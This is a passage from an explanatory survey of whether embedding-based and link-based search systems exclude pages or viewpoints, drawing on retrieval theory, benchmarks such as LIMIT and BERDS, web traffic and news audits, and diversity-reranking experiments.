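The proof compares two queries with different sets of relevant pages. Some page i belongs only to the first set, and some page j only to the second. The first query must score i at least 2γ above j, and the second must score j at least 2γ above i. Since two embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, this is possible only if the queries are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. A ball's volume grows with the d-th power of its radius, so there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d queries. Each set needs its own query, so this is also the maximum number of sets.

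With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, the minimum dimensions are as follows.

| Pages in the index | 2 results | 10 results | 100 results | 1,000 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 90 | 809 | 7,137 |

For an ordinary page of ten results, the bound is well below the size of current embeddings. It exceeds that size for a list of 1,000 candidates from 10 billion pages, but only if the system must be able to return every possible set of 1,000, including sets of pages that have nothing in common. Weller and colleagues reply that people increasingly ask for unusual combinations, such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels".

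The number of dimensions needed also depends heavily on the required margin. With no required margin, about 2k dimensions are enough to return any k pages from a collection of any size. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) analysed a construction that can return any pair from a million pages with only five dimensions, but its guaranteed margin is only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, far smaller than a computer's usual rounding errors. They also proved that achieving the best possible margin takes a number of dimensions proportional to k × log(n/k), where n is the number of pages. For ten results, an index of a billion pages needs only about 60% more dimensions than an index of a million, which helps explain why embeddings work as well as they do on very large collections.

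None of these theorems identifies which sets of pages a real system would be unable to return. An unreachable pair might be a health agency's page and a cardiologist's dissent, or two pages about unrelated subjects. Each page in the pair can still appear with other pages, so the bound does not show that minority or fringe sources are the ones that disappear.

### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, which has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a fictional person likes. Its 1,000 queries take the form "Who likes X?", and exactly two documents answer each one. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, which can form 1,035 pairs, so the test uses almost every possible pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents.

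The scores below give the percentage of relevant documents that each system found, using its full embedding size.

| System | Full test, top 2 | Full test, top 100 | Small test, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (several vectors per document) | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| Promptriever | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | 2.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embed | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
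| E5-Mistral | 1.3 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 Embed | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 0.4 | 3.3 | 19.4 |

BM25 did well because the queries and documents used the same words. When the researchers replaced the items in the small test's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3's fell by 38.9%. BM25 then did worse than most of the single-vector models.

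The dimension bound doesn't explain the embedding models' poor scores. When the researchers adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, 12 dimensions were enough for all the pairs in the small test, but the models still failed with up to 4,096.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether good query embeddings exist and, separately, whether models learn to produce them. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known answers to search for the best embedding for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, they found embeddings that retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents. Trained models rarely retrieved more than 50%. After extra training on LIMIT, a Qwen3 model answered every training query correctly but retrieved only 6.8% of the relevant documents for new queries.

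The 95% figure is a generous standard, because no real system knows the answers in advance. Wikum and colleagues also say their training method may account for part of the gap, and other researchers have reportedly closed much of the gap on LIMIT with further training. Still, the results suggest that the main difficulty is learning where to place a query, and rarely a lack of dimensions.

### Several vectors per page

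Multi-vector retrieval keeps a separate embedding for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The system finds the most similar token on the page for each token in the query, then averages the similarity scores of these pairs. A page can therefore match one part of a query with its first paragraph and another part with its last.

*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proved that some retrieval tasks need a far larger representation with one vector than with several. Each task has m requirements, and a document can meet each requirement in several ways, as when a shopper wants a coat that is black or brown and made of wool or denim. To rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one, a single embedding needs a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with m, while the total size of a multi-vector representation grows only in proportion to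 m⁶. Jayaram's *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) had already shown an exponential gap for reproducing the scores themselves, but Agarwal and colleagues showed that a fairly small single embedding could still rank the documents in Jayaram's example correctly.

The new proof is about growth rates and would be useless as a design, because even with two requirements, its multi-vector version uses about 772 million vectors per document. The researchers therefore built a more realistic test, ANDOR, with 50,000 fictional clothing products. Each query names seven to nine categories, such as colour and material, and accepts several options in each. For each query, exactly two products meet all the requirements, and the researchers designed another 36 to 40 to fail only one, two or three.

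Without extra training, GTE-ModernColBERT found 87% more of the right products in its top 100 than Cohere Embed v4, the best of the four single-vector models tested. Jina Embeddings v4 allows the fairest comparison because it can produce either one vector or several. With the same extra training, its multi-vector version found 105% more of the right products in the top two and 62% more in the top 100 than its single-vector version. But each query has only two right answers, so five dimensions would be enough in principle. This gap therefore also seems to come from what models learn in practice.

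Multi-vector retrieval takes much more storage. Jina uses 128 numbers per token, so a 1,000-word page needs at least 128,000, compared with 2,048 for Jina's single embedding. Dividing pages into passages and embedding each one separately takes less storage than multi-vector retrieval and preserves details that a single embedding can lose. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that a single embedding for a page with several themes dilutes its details in favour of the dominant themes. For example, a long medical review's embedding may barely reflect its one paragraph on a dissenting view. Dividing the page can make that paragraph easier to find, but it can also remove context. A passage that describes a myth may look like an endorsement without the heading that calls it a myth.

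### Pages near many queries and pages near few

A page that could rank first for some query may never appear if nobody asks that query. In many embedding collections, a few items are among the nearest neighbours of a large number of queries while others are near almost none, a pattern researchers call hubness. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) attributes it partly to items near the centre of a collection being closer to everything else. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) found hubness in several systems that search for videos from written descriptions, with some videos coming up extremely often and others never.

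*HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 queries on 100,000 text passages and kept the top ten results for each. In one design, which the paper's theory had predicted would do badly, 97.45% of the passages never appeared, and the other 2,550 filled an average of 27 places each. Even a system that spread results as evenly as possible would leave out at least 30% of the passages, because 6,980 queries with ten results each provide only 69,800 places.

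Keyword search also makes some documents easier to retrieve than others. Researchers measure this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all documents are equally easy to retrieve and 1 if only one document is ever retrieved (*A Comparative Analysis of Retrievability and PageRank Measures*, 2023). *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (2024) found coefficients above 0.6 for BM25 on three collections, using real search logs. Some of that inequality reflects what people search for. Because these studies used different collections and measures, they can't show whether embedding search spreads attention more or less evenly than keyword search.

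### Rare topics in crowded neighbourhoods

The most direct evidence about which pages are hard to reach comes from *The Crowded Embedding Space*, where Ashrafi and Roth (2026) argue that pages on a popular topic can push out pages on a similar but rarer one. In their model, the chance that the right page ranks first is about e^(−c), where c is the expected number of other pages closer to the query. The chance is 37% when c is 1 and 5% when c is 3.

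One test started with 50 film noir plots and added more and more plots from action, thriller and crime films. After about 2,000 additions, fewer than 20% of the noir plots had another noir plot as their nearest neighbour. In a similar test, 100 posts about Mac hardware were mixed with posts on 19 other topics. The success rate fell from nearly 100% to about 20% as the number of posts on other topics grew to 15,000. A reranker didn't solve the problem, even with a longer list of candidates.

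These experiments show that crowding happens, but not that embeddings are especially prone to it. Adding thousands of competitors makes any search harder, and the main experiments included no keyword system for comparison. Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable, since a noir plot can resemble an ordinary crime plot. "Minority" here means a rare topic, not a minority viewpoint on a popular one.

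Popularity can also affect embeddings through training. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (2023) found that recommenders with too few dimensions favoured already popular items, which skewed the data for later training. The result may not apply to retrievers that learn only from text, because those recommenders learned from users' behaviour. It is more relevant to models such as Google's RankEmbed, which learns partly from search logs.

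If crowding works as Ashrafi and Roth describe, a page is at risk when many similar pages surround it, regardless of its quality. Hundreds of general articles on water safety could crowd out a small water board's notice about a leak, and thousands of supplement sellers' pages about an obscure herb could crowd out the few written by doctors. Ashrafi and Roth suggest filtering by labels such as genre before comparing embeddings. A search engine could similarly restrict a search to health agencies or to one town if its index records who published each page and which area it covers.

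## Studies of link-based search: did it favour established sites?

When search engines began to rank pages by links, researchers worried that well-known sites would crowd out small and dissenting ones. They tested this by mapping links, measuring visits and recording search results. Their findings are the baseline for judging whether newer systems favour well-known sites more or less than link-based search did.

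### The fear of exclusion

Introna and Nissenbaum (2000), in *Shaping the Web*, argued that search engines systematically excluded some kinds of site and favoured others, partly by design and partly by accident. They thought this would narrow the web's role in society and doubted that market forces would correct it.

An engine can exclude a site by leaving it out of the index or by ranking it so low that nobody sees it. At the time, even the leading engines indexed only a small fraction of the web, which Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality*, a summary of the article, put at about 800 million pages.

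Link-based ranking could make the second problem worse over time. A site with many incoming links ranks high, so more people find it. Some of them then link to it, which raises its rank further.

### Links between political sites

In 2003, the political scientist Matthew Hindman and two researchers from NEC Research Laboratories, Kostas Tsioutsiouliklis and Judy Johnson, presented a theory they called "Googlearchy", the rule of the most heavily linked. They predicted that a few sites would dominate every subject, that these sites' lead would sustain itself, and that search engines would concentrate visits at least as much as random surfing would.

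Hindman's *Voice, Equality, and the Internet* (2007) describes the study in full. The team chose six political topics and made two lists of 200 prominent sites for each, one from Google's results and one from Yahoo's directory. A program followed links up to three steps away from each list and downloaded about three million pages in total. A classifier then picked out the pages on the relevant topic. People checked 500 of its choices and found nine mistakes.

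These are the results of the six crawls that started from Google's lists.

| Topic | Sites found | Links to top site | Links to top 10 | Links to top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 1,015 | 31.1% | 70.6% | 88.8% |
| Death penalty | 781 | 15.9% | 53.5% | 88.5% |
| Gun control | 630 | 39.2% | 76.8% | 95.9% |
| US presidency | 1,070 | 21.9% | 65.3% | 90.9% |
| US Congress | 1,350 | 22.0% | 51.4% | 82.3% |
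| General politics | 3,243 | 13.0% | 44.0% | 74.0% |

The percentages probably overstate how much sites endorsed one another, because they include links between pages of the same site. Those made up a large portion of the links, but the distribution stayed very unequal without them. The crawls also started from sites that were already prominent, so they show the part of the web a searcher was likely to encounter.

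Both sides of a debate could be visible even when a few sites dominated. In the two abortion crawls, sites supporting abortion rights outnumbered those opposing them by about three to one, but each side had its own small group of dominant sites. The smaller side was more concentrated. A minority viewpoint could therefore be easy to find even if most of the sites holding it were not.

Links are also only a rough guide to visits. In a separate set of 120,000 visits by 60,000 users, the correlation between a site's links and its visits was 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the 500 most visited sites, it fell to 0.12, so link counts could help identify the most popular sites but gave little indication of which smaller ones had readers.

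### Links compared with visits

Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) tested the prediction about search engines directly in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*. As a baseline, they assumed that if people only followed links, a site's visits would be proportional to its incoming links.

They then calculated what would happen if people found pages only through a search engine that ranked by PageRank. In a sample of seven million queries to the search engine AltaVista, the second result got about a third as many clicks as the first, and the tenth got about a fortieth. Combining this with the relationship between links and position, they predicted that a page's visits would grow in proportion to the number of links pointing to it, raised to the power 1.8, so a page with ten times the links would get about 63 times the visits.

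The real figures were link counts for 28,164 sites from Yahoo and three months of visits from Alexa, a company whose browser toolbar recorded the pages people viewed. Visits grew more slowly with links than either model predicted. Over part of the range, visits grew roughly as links to the power 0.8, so a site with ten times the links had about six times the visits. Among the most heavily linked sites, visits levelled off.

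These exponents strongly affect how concentrated links are. For example, if the second of 1,000 sites had half as many links as the first, the third had a third as many, and so on, the top ten would have 39% of all the links.

| Relationship | Visits from ten times the links | Top ten sites' share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Following links only (power 1) | 10 times | 39% |
| Predicted effect of search (power 1.8) | 63 times | 90% |
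| Fitted to the 2006 data (power 0.8) | 6 times | 23% |

### How specific queries help small sites

Fortunato and colleagues attributed the result to what people search for. The prediction assumed that every search ranks the whole web, but a real query matches only some pages, and the most popular sites are often not among them.

Suppose an index holds a million pages and each query matches a random 1,000 of them. The page with the 1,000th-highest PageRank appears in results as often as the page with the highest, and when it appears, only one page on average ranks above it. If every query returned the whole index, the top page would get about 63,000 times as many clicks as the 1,000th. In the team's simulations of narrow queries, the two pages had about the same chance of a click.

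Real queries range from very narrow to very broad. Menczer, Fortunato and colleagues measured how many results 200,000 real queries returned, then simulated 4.5 million searches with the same mix of narrow and broad queries. The simulated visits closely matched the real ones across sites whose link counts differed by a factor of up to 10,000. Their slides, *Googlearchy or Googlocracy?*, call this more equal outcome "Googlocracy".

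The match is good evidence that specific queries matter, but it doesn't prove that search caused the pattern. Alexa's figures included visits from links, bookmarks and emails as well as searches, and its toolbar users may not have been typical. The team also suggested another explanation, that people may be less inclined to link to sites that search engines already make easy to find. Sites benefit only if they are about something people look for, and a small site on the same broad subject as thousands of others gains little.

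### Whether the two findings conflict

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Hindman's team measured how unequally links were distributed, while Fortunato's team measured how visits changed with links. Both can be right, since in the example above the top 1% of sites still get 23% of the visits at the lowest exponent. The two measures are easy to confuse. *Does the Web Democratize Politics?*, a note from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on a talk by Hindman, treats them as the same, moving from links to traffic within one sentence.

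The studies conflict over the prediction that search engines concentrate visits at least as much as random surfing would, and the 2006 data are evidence against it. Hindman replied that the dispute was only about whether search slightly reduced or slightly increased inequality, and that nobody had denied the inequality itself. That is true, but accepting it means abandoning much of the case against search engines in particular.

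A larger study, *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure* (Nikolov, Lalmas and colleagues, 2018), analysed nearly 2.4 billion clicks by users of Yahoo's toolbar in 2014 and 2015. Visits were proportional to PageRank, as would be expected if people only followed links. Popular sites no longer had the disadvantage that Fortunato's team had found, but visits still did not rise as steeply with PageRank as the feedback theory predicted.

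The later study also separated visits by where people came from. Search engines sent people to popular sites less than email or social media did, and led to the widest range of sites. Nikolov and colleagues suggested that the growth of social media might explain why visits overall had become more concentrated since 2006. For visits to about 3,200 news sites, however, popular outlets dominated much more, and search had little advantage over the other routes.

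### Concentration in Google's news results

Audits of Google's news results also found that a few outlets dominated. Nicholas Diakopoulos and Daniel Trielli of Northwestern University studied the "Top Stories" box, which often appears above the ordinary results. As Diakopoulos reported in CJR's *Audit suggests Google favors a small number of major outlets* (2019), they ran more than 200 queries about news events in November 2017, repeating each every minute for 24 hours, and counted an impression each time an article appeared.

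Of the 678 sources that appeared, 20 received more than half of the impressions. CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* together received 23%. Counting sources alone could obscure this concentration. A search for "rex tillerson", then the US secretary of state, returned 38 sources over the day, but two of them received 75% of the impressions.

The audit also compared the political lean of the articles Google selected with that of the articles available. It classed outlets by the politics of the people who shared them on Facebook. In GDELT, a large database of news articles, left-leaning outlets had 2.2 times as many articles on the same queries as right-leaning ones. In Top Stories, the ratio was 3.2. Much of the imbalance therefore existed before Google ranked anything, and Google's selection increased it.

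Nechushtai, Zamith and Lewis (2023), in *More of the Same?*, tested whether different people saw different outlets. In May 2019, they paid 1,598 people across the United States to search for "immigration", "state Republicans", "Trump" or "crime" while signed in to their own accounts, and to submit the top three links. On Google News, 93.8% of liberals and 85.2% of conservatives who searched for "immigration" saw *The New York Times*. Google News and Top Stories mostly showed large national outlets and rarely local ones. Google's ordinary results included more reference sites, such as Wikipedia, and more official sites of relevant organisations.

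Both audits used popular or very broad queries. The explanation by Fortunato and colleagues would predict the most concentration for these, since thousands of pages match and large sites are nearly always among them. A search for a planning dispute in a named village might well have returned the local paper. The audits show which sites dominated the main news topics of the day, and their figures should not be applied to search as a whole.

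### Data voids and the 2016 Holocaust result

The specific queries that help small good sites can also help small bad ones. Google's Holocaust-denial result, mentioned earlier, is an example. In December 2016, as Bradshaw (2019), in *Disinformation optimised*, recounts, the first result for the question was an article on a neo-Nazi site headed "Top 10 reasons why the Holocaust didn't happen". Similar pages took third, fifth, seventh and ninth place. Three of the top five results were therefore denial pages, and the top five attract about 90% of clicks, according to the web-tracking study *You are how (and where) you search?*

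Golebiewski and boyd use the term "data void" for a search term on which little reliable material exists. The Holocaust is thoroughly documented, but few reliable pages matched the wording of this search. Historians and museums wrote about how it happened and who was responsible, and had little reason to publish pages asking whether it happened, while deniers asked that question constantly. A search engine that looked for pages close to the searcher's words would mostly find deniers' pages, and thousands of links to a museum's site could not help a page that matched the query poorly.

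This is the most likely explanation, but only Google could see the scores. Links from people condemning the pages may have contributed too.

Embeddings could help with a data void when reliable pages exist that use different words from the query, but not when there is no reliable page to find, as may happen with an hour-old rumour.

Bradshaw also examined how often such gaps helped unreliable sites, tracking 29 "junk news" sites from January 2016 to March 2019. Each site had failed at least three of five tests covering matters such as professionalism, credibility and bias. A marketing company supplied 88,662 search phrases for which the sites had appeared in Google's top 50. Breitbart came first for 1,006 phrases, the Daily Caller for 957 and ZeroHedge for 807.

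Many of these first-place rankings came from searches for the site's own name. Others came from phrases that few mainstream outlets would use, such as "gun control myths" and "Obama illegal alien", but most of these phrases did not keep a junk site in first place for long. Junk sites seem to have been rare in ordinary political searches. Bradshaw cites a study of searches for congressional candidates before the 2016 election, in which only 1.5% of results came from sites that fact-checkers had flagged as fake news.

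From August 2017, after Google announced changes to its ranking, the junk sites appeared for far fewer search phrases, while mainstream outlets gradually appeared for more. The leading junk sites recovered some of the loss after almost a year. The timing suggests that Google's changes worked, although the study could not rule out other causes.

### Separating links from other causes

None of these studies could isolate the effect of ranking by links. By the time of the news audits, Google combined links with many other signals, and any of them could have put CNN at the top. Freshness is one candidate. In Top Stories, 83.5% of the articles were less than a day old, and a preference for new articles favours newsrooms that publish constantly. Diakopoulos wrote that the audit could not show why some sources dominated.

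The rankings also changed in ways that links don't obviously explain. Fox News hardly appeared in Google News in a similar study from 2016, but was often among the top results that Nechushtai and colleagues collected in 2019.

Cause and effect are just as hard to separate in the studies of visits. Links bring visitors, some of whom create more links. A useful site would tend to gain both even without search engines, so a correlation between links and visits cannot show how much the engine contributed.

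A direct test would run the same queries on the same index with and without links in the ranking. The closest evidence in Hindman's book is a comparison by Ding and colleagues (2002) of PageRank with HITS, a very different formula that also uses links. Both ranked pages in nearly the same order as a count of incoming links. The choice of link formula therefore seems to matter little, but the comparison did not include a ranking that ignored links.

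## Experiments on viewpoints in retrieval

Unlike audits and traffic studies, laboratory experiments can separate the effects of different ranking methods, because researchers can use the same pages and change only the retriever or the query. Most of these experiments leave out links, clicks and quality scores.

### Covering every position in five passages

*Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) introduces BERDS, a test built from 3,208 contentious questions, such as "Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?" The questions come from a debate website, a set of paired arguments and counterarguments, and American opinion surveys. Each question has a list of positions, usually one for and one against. GPT-4 wrote most of these positions.

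The experiments used three collections, all divided into 100-word passages: Wikipedia, with 22 million passages; Sphere, a snapshot of the web, with 906 million; and the text of Google's top 100 results for each question, with about 4,500 passages per question. The main score is the percentage of questions for which the top five passages contain every listed position. This is stricter than the average share of positions found, since a retriever that always found only one of two positions would score 0. Precision is the percentage of the five passages that contain at least one listed position.

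| Retriever | Precision, web snapshot | All positions, web snapshot | All positions, Google pages | All positions, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 46.1 | 24.7 | 21.6 | 8.2 |
| DPR | 11.0 | 3.9 | Not tested | 6.2 |
| Contriever | 55.3 | 30.6 | 26.4 | 14.4 |
| TART | 61.7 | 36.0 | 27.6 | 15.4 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 67.2 | 39.5 | 35.4 | 17.9 |

DPR is the dense retriever by Karpukhin and colleagues. TART reranks Contriever's top 100 results. NV-Embed-v2, a much larger model, led a standard ranking of embedding models in October 2024.

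The later dense retrievers beat BM25 on all three collections. DPR failed on the web snapshot, probably because it was trained only on Wikipedia. Embeddings would therefore seem to hide viewpoints if BM25 were compared only with DPR, but the opposite would seem true if it were compared with NV-Embed-v2.

Even so, the best retriever missed at least one position on about 60% of the questions. Passages covering the missing positions usually existed. When Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from every retriever except NV-Embed-v2, the pool covered all positions for 89% of questions on the web snapshot, 81% on the Google pages and 63% on Wikipedia. Contriever's top 100 passages from the web snapshot covered every position for 83% of questions, but on those questions it took about 18 passages on average to cover them all.

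The precision figures suggest that the retrieved passages that state a position often all take the same side. About two-thirds of NV-Embed-v2's passages from the web snapshot stated a position. If each of those were equally likely to take either side, independently of the others, five passages would cover both sides of a two-sided question about 75% of the time. The actual figure was 39.5%. Some of the shortfall comes from questions with few relevant passages, and some from the small number of questions with more than two positions, but these seem unlikely to explain all of it.

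A language model was used to label whether each passage contained each position. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, about as often as a second person's did. However, only one in six pairs of passage and position was a match, so answering "no" every time would have scored about 83%. The comparisons between retrievers are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. The pooled figures may be somewhat too high, since each extra passage adds another chance of a false match.

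### A tilt towards the side in the question

Chen and Choi found that when the top five passages retrieved by BM25, DPR, Contriever and TART contained only one side, it was usually the side that answered "yes". Part of the cause may be that the web contains more passages that support the claims people ask about, but a test with a balanced collection suggests that there are other causes too.

*Beyond Relevance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested retrievers on a collection with equal numbers of claims for and against each argument, using queries that didn't ask for either side. Of the relevant claims retrieved, 56% were supportive with BM25 and with DPR, 59% with two versions of SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model, and 66% with Contriever. The Contriever result is doubtful because, in another part of the study, the model ranked the right passage in the top five out of only 864 just 1.5%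 of the time, compared with 0.6% expected from guessing. The researchers may have made a mistake in running it.

BM25 also favors sources that support a claim, so embeddings are not the only cause of the tilt. Supporters tend to repeat the claim's terms, while opponents often raise other considerations, and both kinds of retriever rank text higher when it repeats those terms.

Zhao and colleagues also report a tilt towards right-wing outlets in a balanced news collection, where BM25's successful results were 44% right, 28% left and 28% centre. This evidence is weaker because it may rest on very few articles. Contriever's corresponding shares of 42.9%, 28.6% and 28.6% are exactly what seven articles would produce. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of either tilt in current retrievers is uncertain.

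Chen and Choi then replaced the questions with statements. They searched for "ChatGPT will do more harm than good" and, separately, for the opposite claim, and measured the lean of the top five passages as

(p − n)/p

where p is the percentage of passages that support the original claim and n the percentage that oppose it. On Wikipedia, every retriever they examined moved towards whichever side the query took. The web collections gave the same result except with DPR. The measure is lopsided, because 20% for and 10% against gives 0.5 while the reverse gives −1, so the direction of these shifts means more than their size.

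Chen and Choi call this retriever sycophancy, after the tendency of some chatbots to agree with their users. In a retriever, it happens because a statement is more similar to passages that agree with it than to passages that disagree. Someone who types a belief into a search box will therefore tend to find support for it, even without personalisation.

### Reranking for variety

One remedy is to penalise passages that resemble those already chosen. The standard method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), fills the list one place at a time. At each step it picks the passage with the highest value of

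λ × (similarity to the query) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity to any passage already chosen)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts against variety.

In the aspirin example, suppose the official page is already first in the list. A news article that repeats its advice has a relevance of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.95 to the official page. The cardiologist's dissent has a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70. With λ at 0.5, the dissent scores 0.05 and the news article −0.025, so the dissent comes second. With λ at 0.9, the news article scores 0.715 and the dissent 0.65, so the news article comes second. The dissent comes second only if λ is below about 0.71.

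Chen and Choi tuned λ separately for each of eight combinations of retriever and collection. The best value was at least 0.95 in seven and 0.75 in the other, so the variety term had little weight. Reranking Contriever's top 100 results from the web snapshot raised the share of questions with every position covered from 30.6% to 33.6% and lowered precision from 55.3% to 54.4%. Coverage improved in four of the eight combinations, and precision fell in all eight.

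The gains were small partly because pages can differ in text without differing in viewpoint. A page that says healthy adults should take daily aspirin and one that says they shouldn't may have almost identical embeddings, so MMR would treat the second as a repeat. It would count a page on the history of aspirin as adding variety, even though that page takes no side.

In *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG*, Duan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a case in which MMR had to choose survey responses showing how people perceive corruption in institutions, within a limit of 1,024 tokens. It chose responses that covered three of the four perceptions and left out those from people who saw no corruption. Methods that cluster passages and take one from each cluster can fail similarly, because opposing passages may end up in the same cluster.

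Their alternative, LMVU, learns from examples in which the positions are already labelled. For each candidate, the training data record how many new positions it would add to the selection. The model learns to use features such as a candidate's relevance, length and similarity to the chosen passages to predict which candidate adds more. It makes real selections without the labels.

Across four datasets, LMVU improved viewpoint coverage by at most 0.047, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the best competing method on each. On two of them, it covered as many positions as any selection of the same length could. But it chose from pools of evidence already known to be suitable, averaging between 9 and 507 items, which is much easier than searching the web.

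Another approach is to change what counts as similar. In *PRISM*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) created embeddings of news articles in which each number represents a political topic. Its value shows whether the article is closer to a typical left-wing or right-wing treatment of that topic. They then trained classifiers to recognise an article's political lean from its embedding. With a general-purpose embedding model, the classifier was right 48% of the time on one dataset and 69% on another. With PRISM embeddings, accuracy rose to 86% and 74%.

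Sun and colleagues then used ordinary embeddings to judge relevance and PRISM embeddings to judge variety. At the same level of relevance, the results were more politically diverse than those from any other model they tried. But the labels came from ratings of whole outlets, so the method could treat a conservative article in a left-wing newspaper as left-wing. The method also works only for the kind of disagreement its designers chose to represent.

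### Searching from several sides

Query expansion changes the first search instead of reordering its results. In Chen and Choi's version, GPT-4 wrote several different answers to the question without seeing the official list of positions. The retriever searched with each answer, and the system combined the results by taking the top passage from each list in turn.

On the web snapshot, this raised Contriever's coverage of all positions from 30.6% to 33.7% and BM25's from 24.7% to 26.2%, but slightly lowered precision. BM25 gained more on the Google pages, where its coverage rose from 21.6% to 25.0% and its precision from 37.3% to 44.9%. Contriever's coverage there fell from 26.4% to 24.8%. Overall, coverage improved in six of the eight combinations.

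Chen and Choi attribute part of the gain to sycophancy. If retrievers favour the side that a query takes, searching once from each side should find both. This works only if the language model proposes both sides. For the question "Does an increase in choice lead to unhappiness and stress?", the first three answers from GPT-4 all said that it does.

More recent systems address this in their instructions. *DIVERGE* (2026) gives the language model the views found so far and asks for one that is clearly different. *WARP* (2026), a system for summarising a community's opinions, searches separately for positive experiences, complaints and neutral facts to recover documents that similarity search ranks low. One of *WARP*'s fairness criteria rewards answers that include rare opinions, even if those opinions get disproportionate space. That may suit a summary of what sellers think of a company, but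 it could produce false balance on a question of fact.

*MULTI3IR* (Song, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested three newer retrievers that have seven or eight billion parameters and can search both text and images. The questions came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The test's "perspectives" are parts of a full answer and need not conflict. For "Why are so few foods blue?", one perspective is the rarity of blue pigments in nature and another is how people react to blue food.

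The results still concentrated on one perspective. Given only the question, the best retriever's top ten included a listed document for 28.8% of the perspectives. Searching with a written description of each perspective raised coverage by 16 to 35 percentage points, depending on the retriever. Extending the list to the top 100 left this gap about as large. Song and colleagues conclude that the query's embedding is the weak point, since the same document embeddings worked well with better queries. This fits Wikum and colleagues' finding that good query embeddings usually exist but models rarely produce them.

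The gap is probably exaggerated, because Song and colleagues collected the documents by searching with those same descriptions, so the descriptions were bound to be good at finding them again. But newer and larger models still seem to show the basic result from BERDS, that retrievers find one part of a many-sided answer and miss the rest.

The retrieval method SPIN produces several embeddings from one question by adding a different learned vector to the model's internal representation of the question each time. It searches with each embedding and takes results from each list in turn. In its developers' tests, SPIN covered more perspectives than the other methods they compared, and it doesn't need a language model to rewrite every query.

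### Queries with a political lean

Few people search by typing a plain statement of one side, as Chen and Choi did. Their political lean usually shows in which facts they mention and what they take for granted. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested whether these cues affect the results.

The collection had about 17,000 news articles, grouped by story, with equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning sources on each story. For 1,000 of the stories, a language model wrote 3,723 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same article and the same angle, but one was worded as a left-leaning reader might ask it and the other as a right-leaning reader might. For an article on raising the US minimum wage, the left-leaning question was whether the rise was a fair way to reduce inequality and lift people out of poverty,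 and the right-leaning question was whether it would distribute job losses unfairly.

The lean of a set of results is

(right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / k

where k is the number of results, here ten. Seven right-leaning articles, two left-leaning and one from the centre give a lean of 0.5. The gap for a pair is the lean of the right-leaning query's results minus the lean of the left-leaning query's, so it can range from −2 to 2. A positive gap means that each query tended to find articles from its own side.

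| Retriever | Gap, paired queries | Gap after adjusting for vocabulary | Gap, Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.186 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.103 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| BM25 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.195 |

Every retriever favoured the asker's side, so the pattern that Chen and Choi found in older models persists in recent ones. With the paired queries, the gap was nearly twice as large for BM25 and OpenAI's model as for the four open models. Replacing BM25 keyword search with one of those open models would have narrowed the gap in this test.

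The effect was also small. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean of ten results by 0.2. A gap of 0.045 equals one such replacement in every four or five pairs, and a gap of 0.023 equals one in every nine.

The Reddit figures come from real questions by 1,327 people whom two language models both classified as liberal and 1,225 whom both classified as conservative. The Reddit gaps are larger partly because Tang and colleagues counted only articles that two other models judged relevant. Across all ten results, the gaps were about 0.02 to 0.06 for the dense retrievers and close to zero for BM25, but most of BM25's results were off topic. Liberals and conservatives also asked about different subjects, so the Reddit test can't isolate the effect of their politics.

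Tang and colleagues tested whether the retrievers were responding to more than partisan words. They scored each word by how much more often one side's queries used it, then estimated how large the gap would be if both queries in a pair had equally partisan vocabulary. Most of the gap between paired queries remained.

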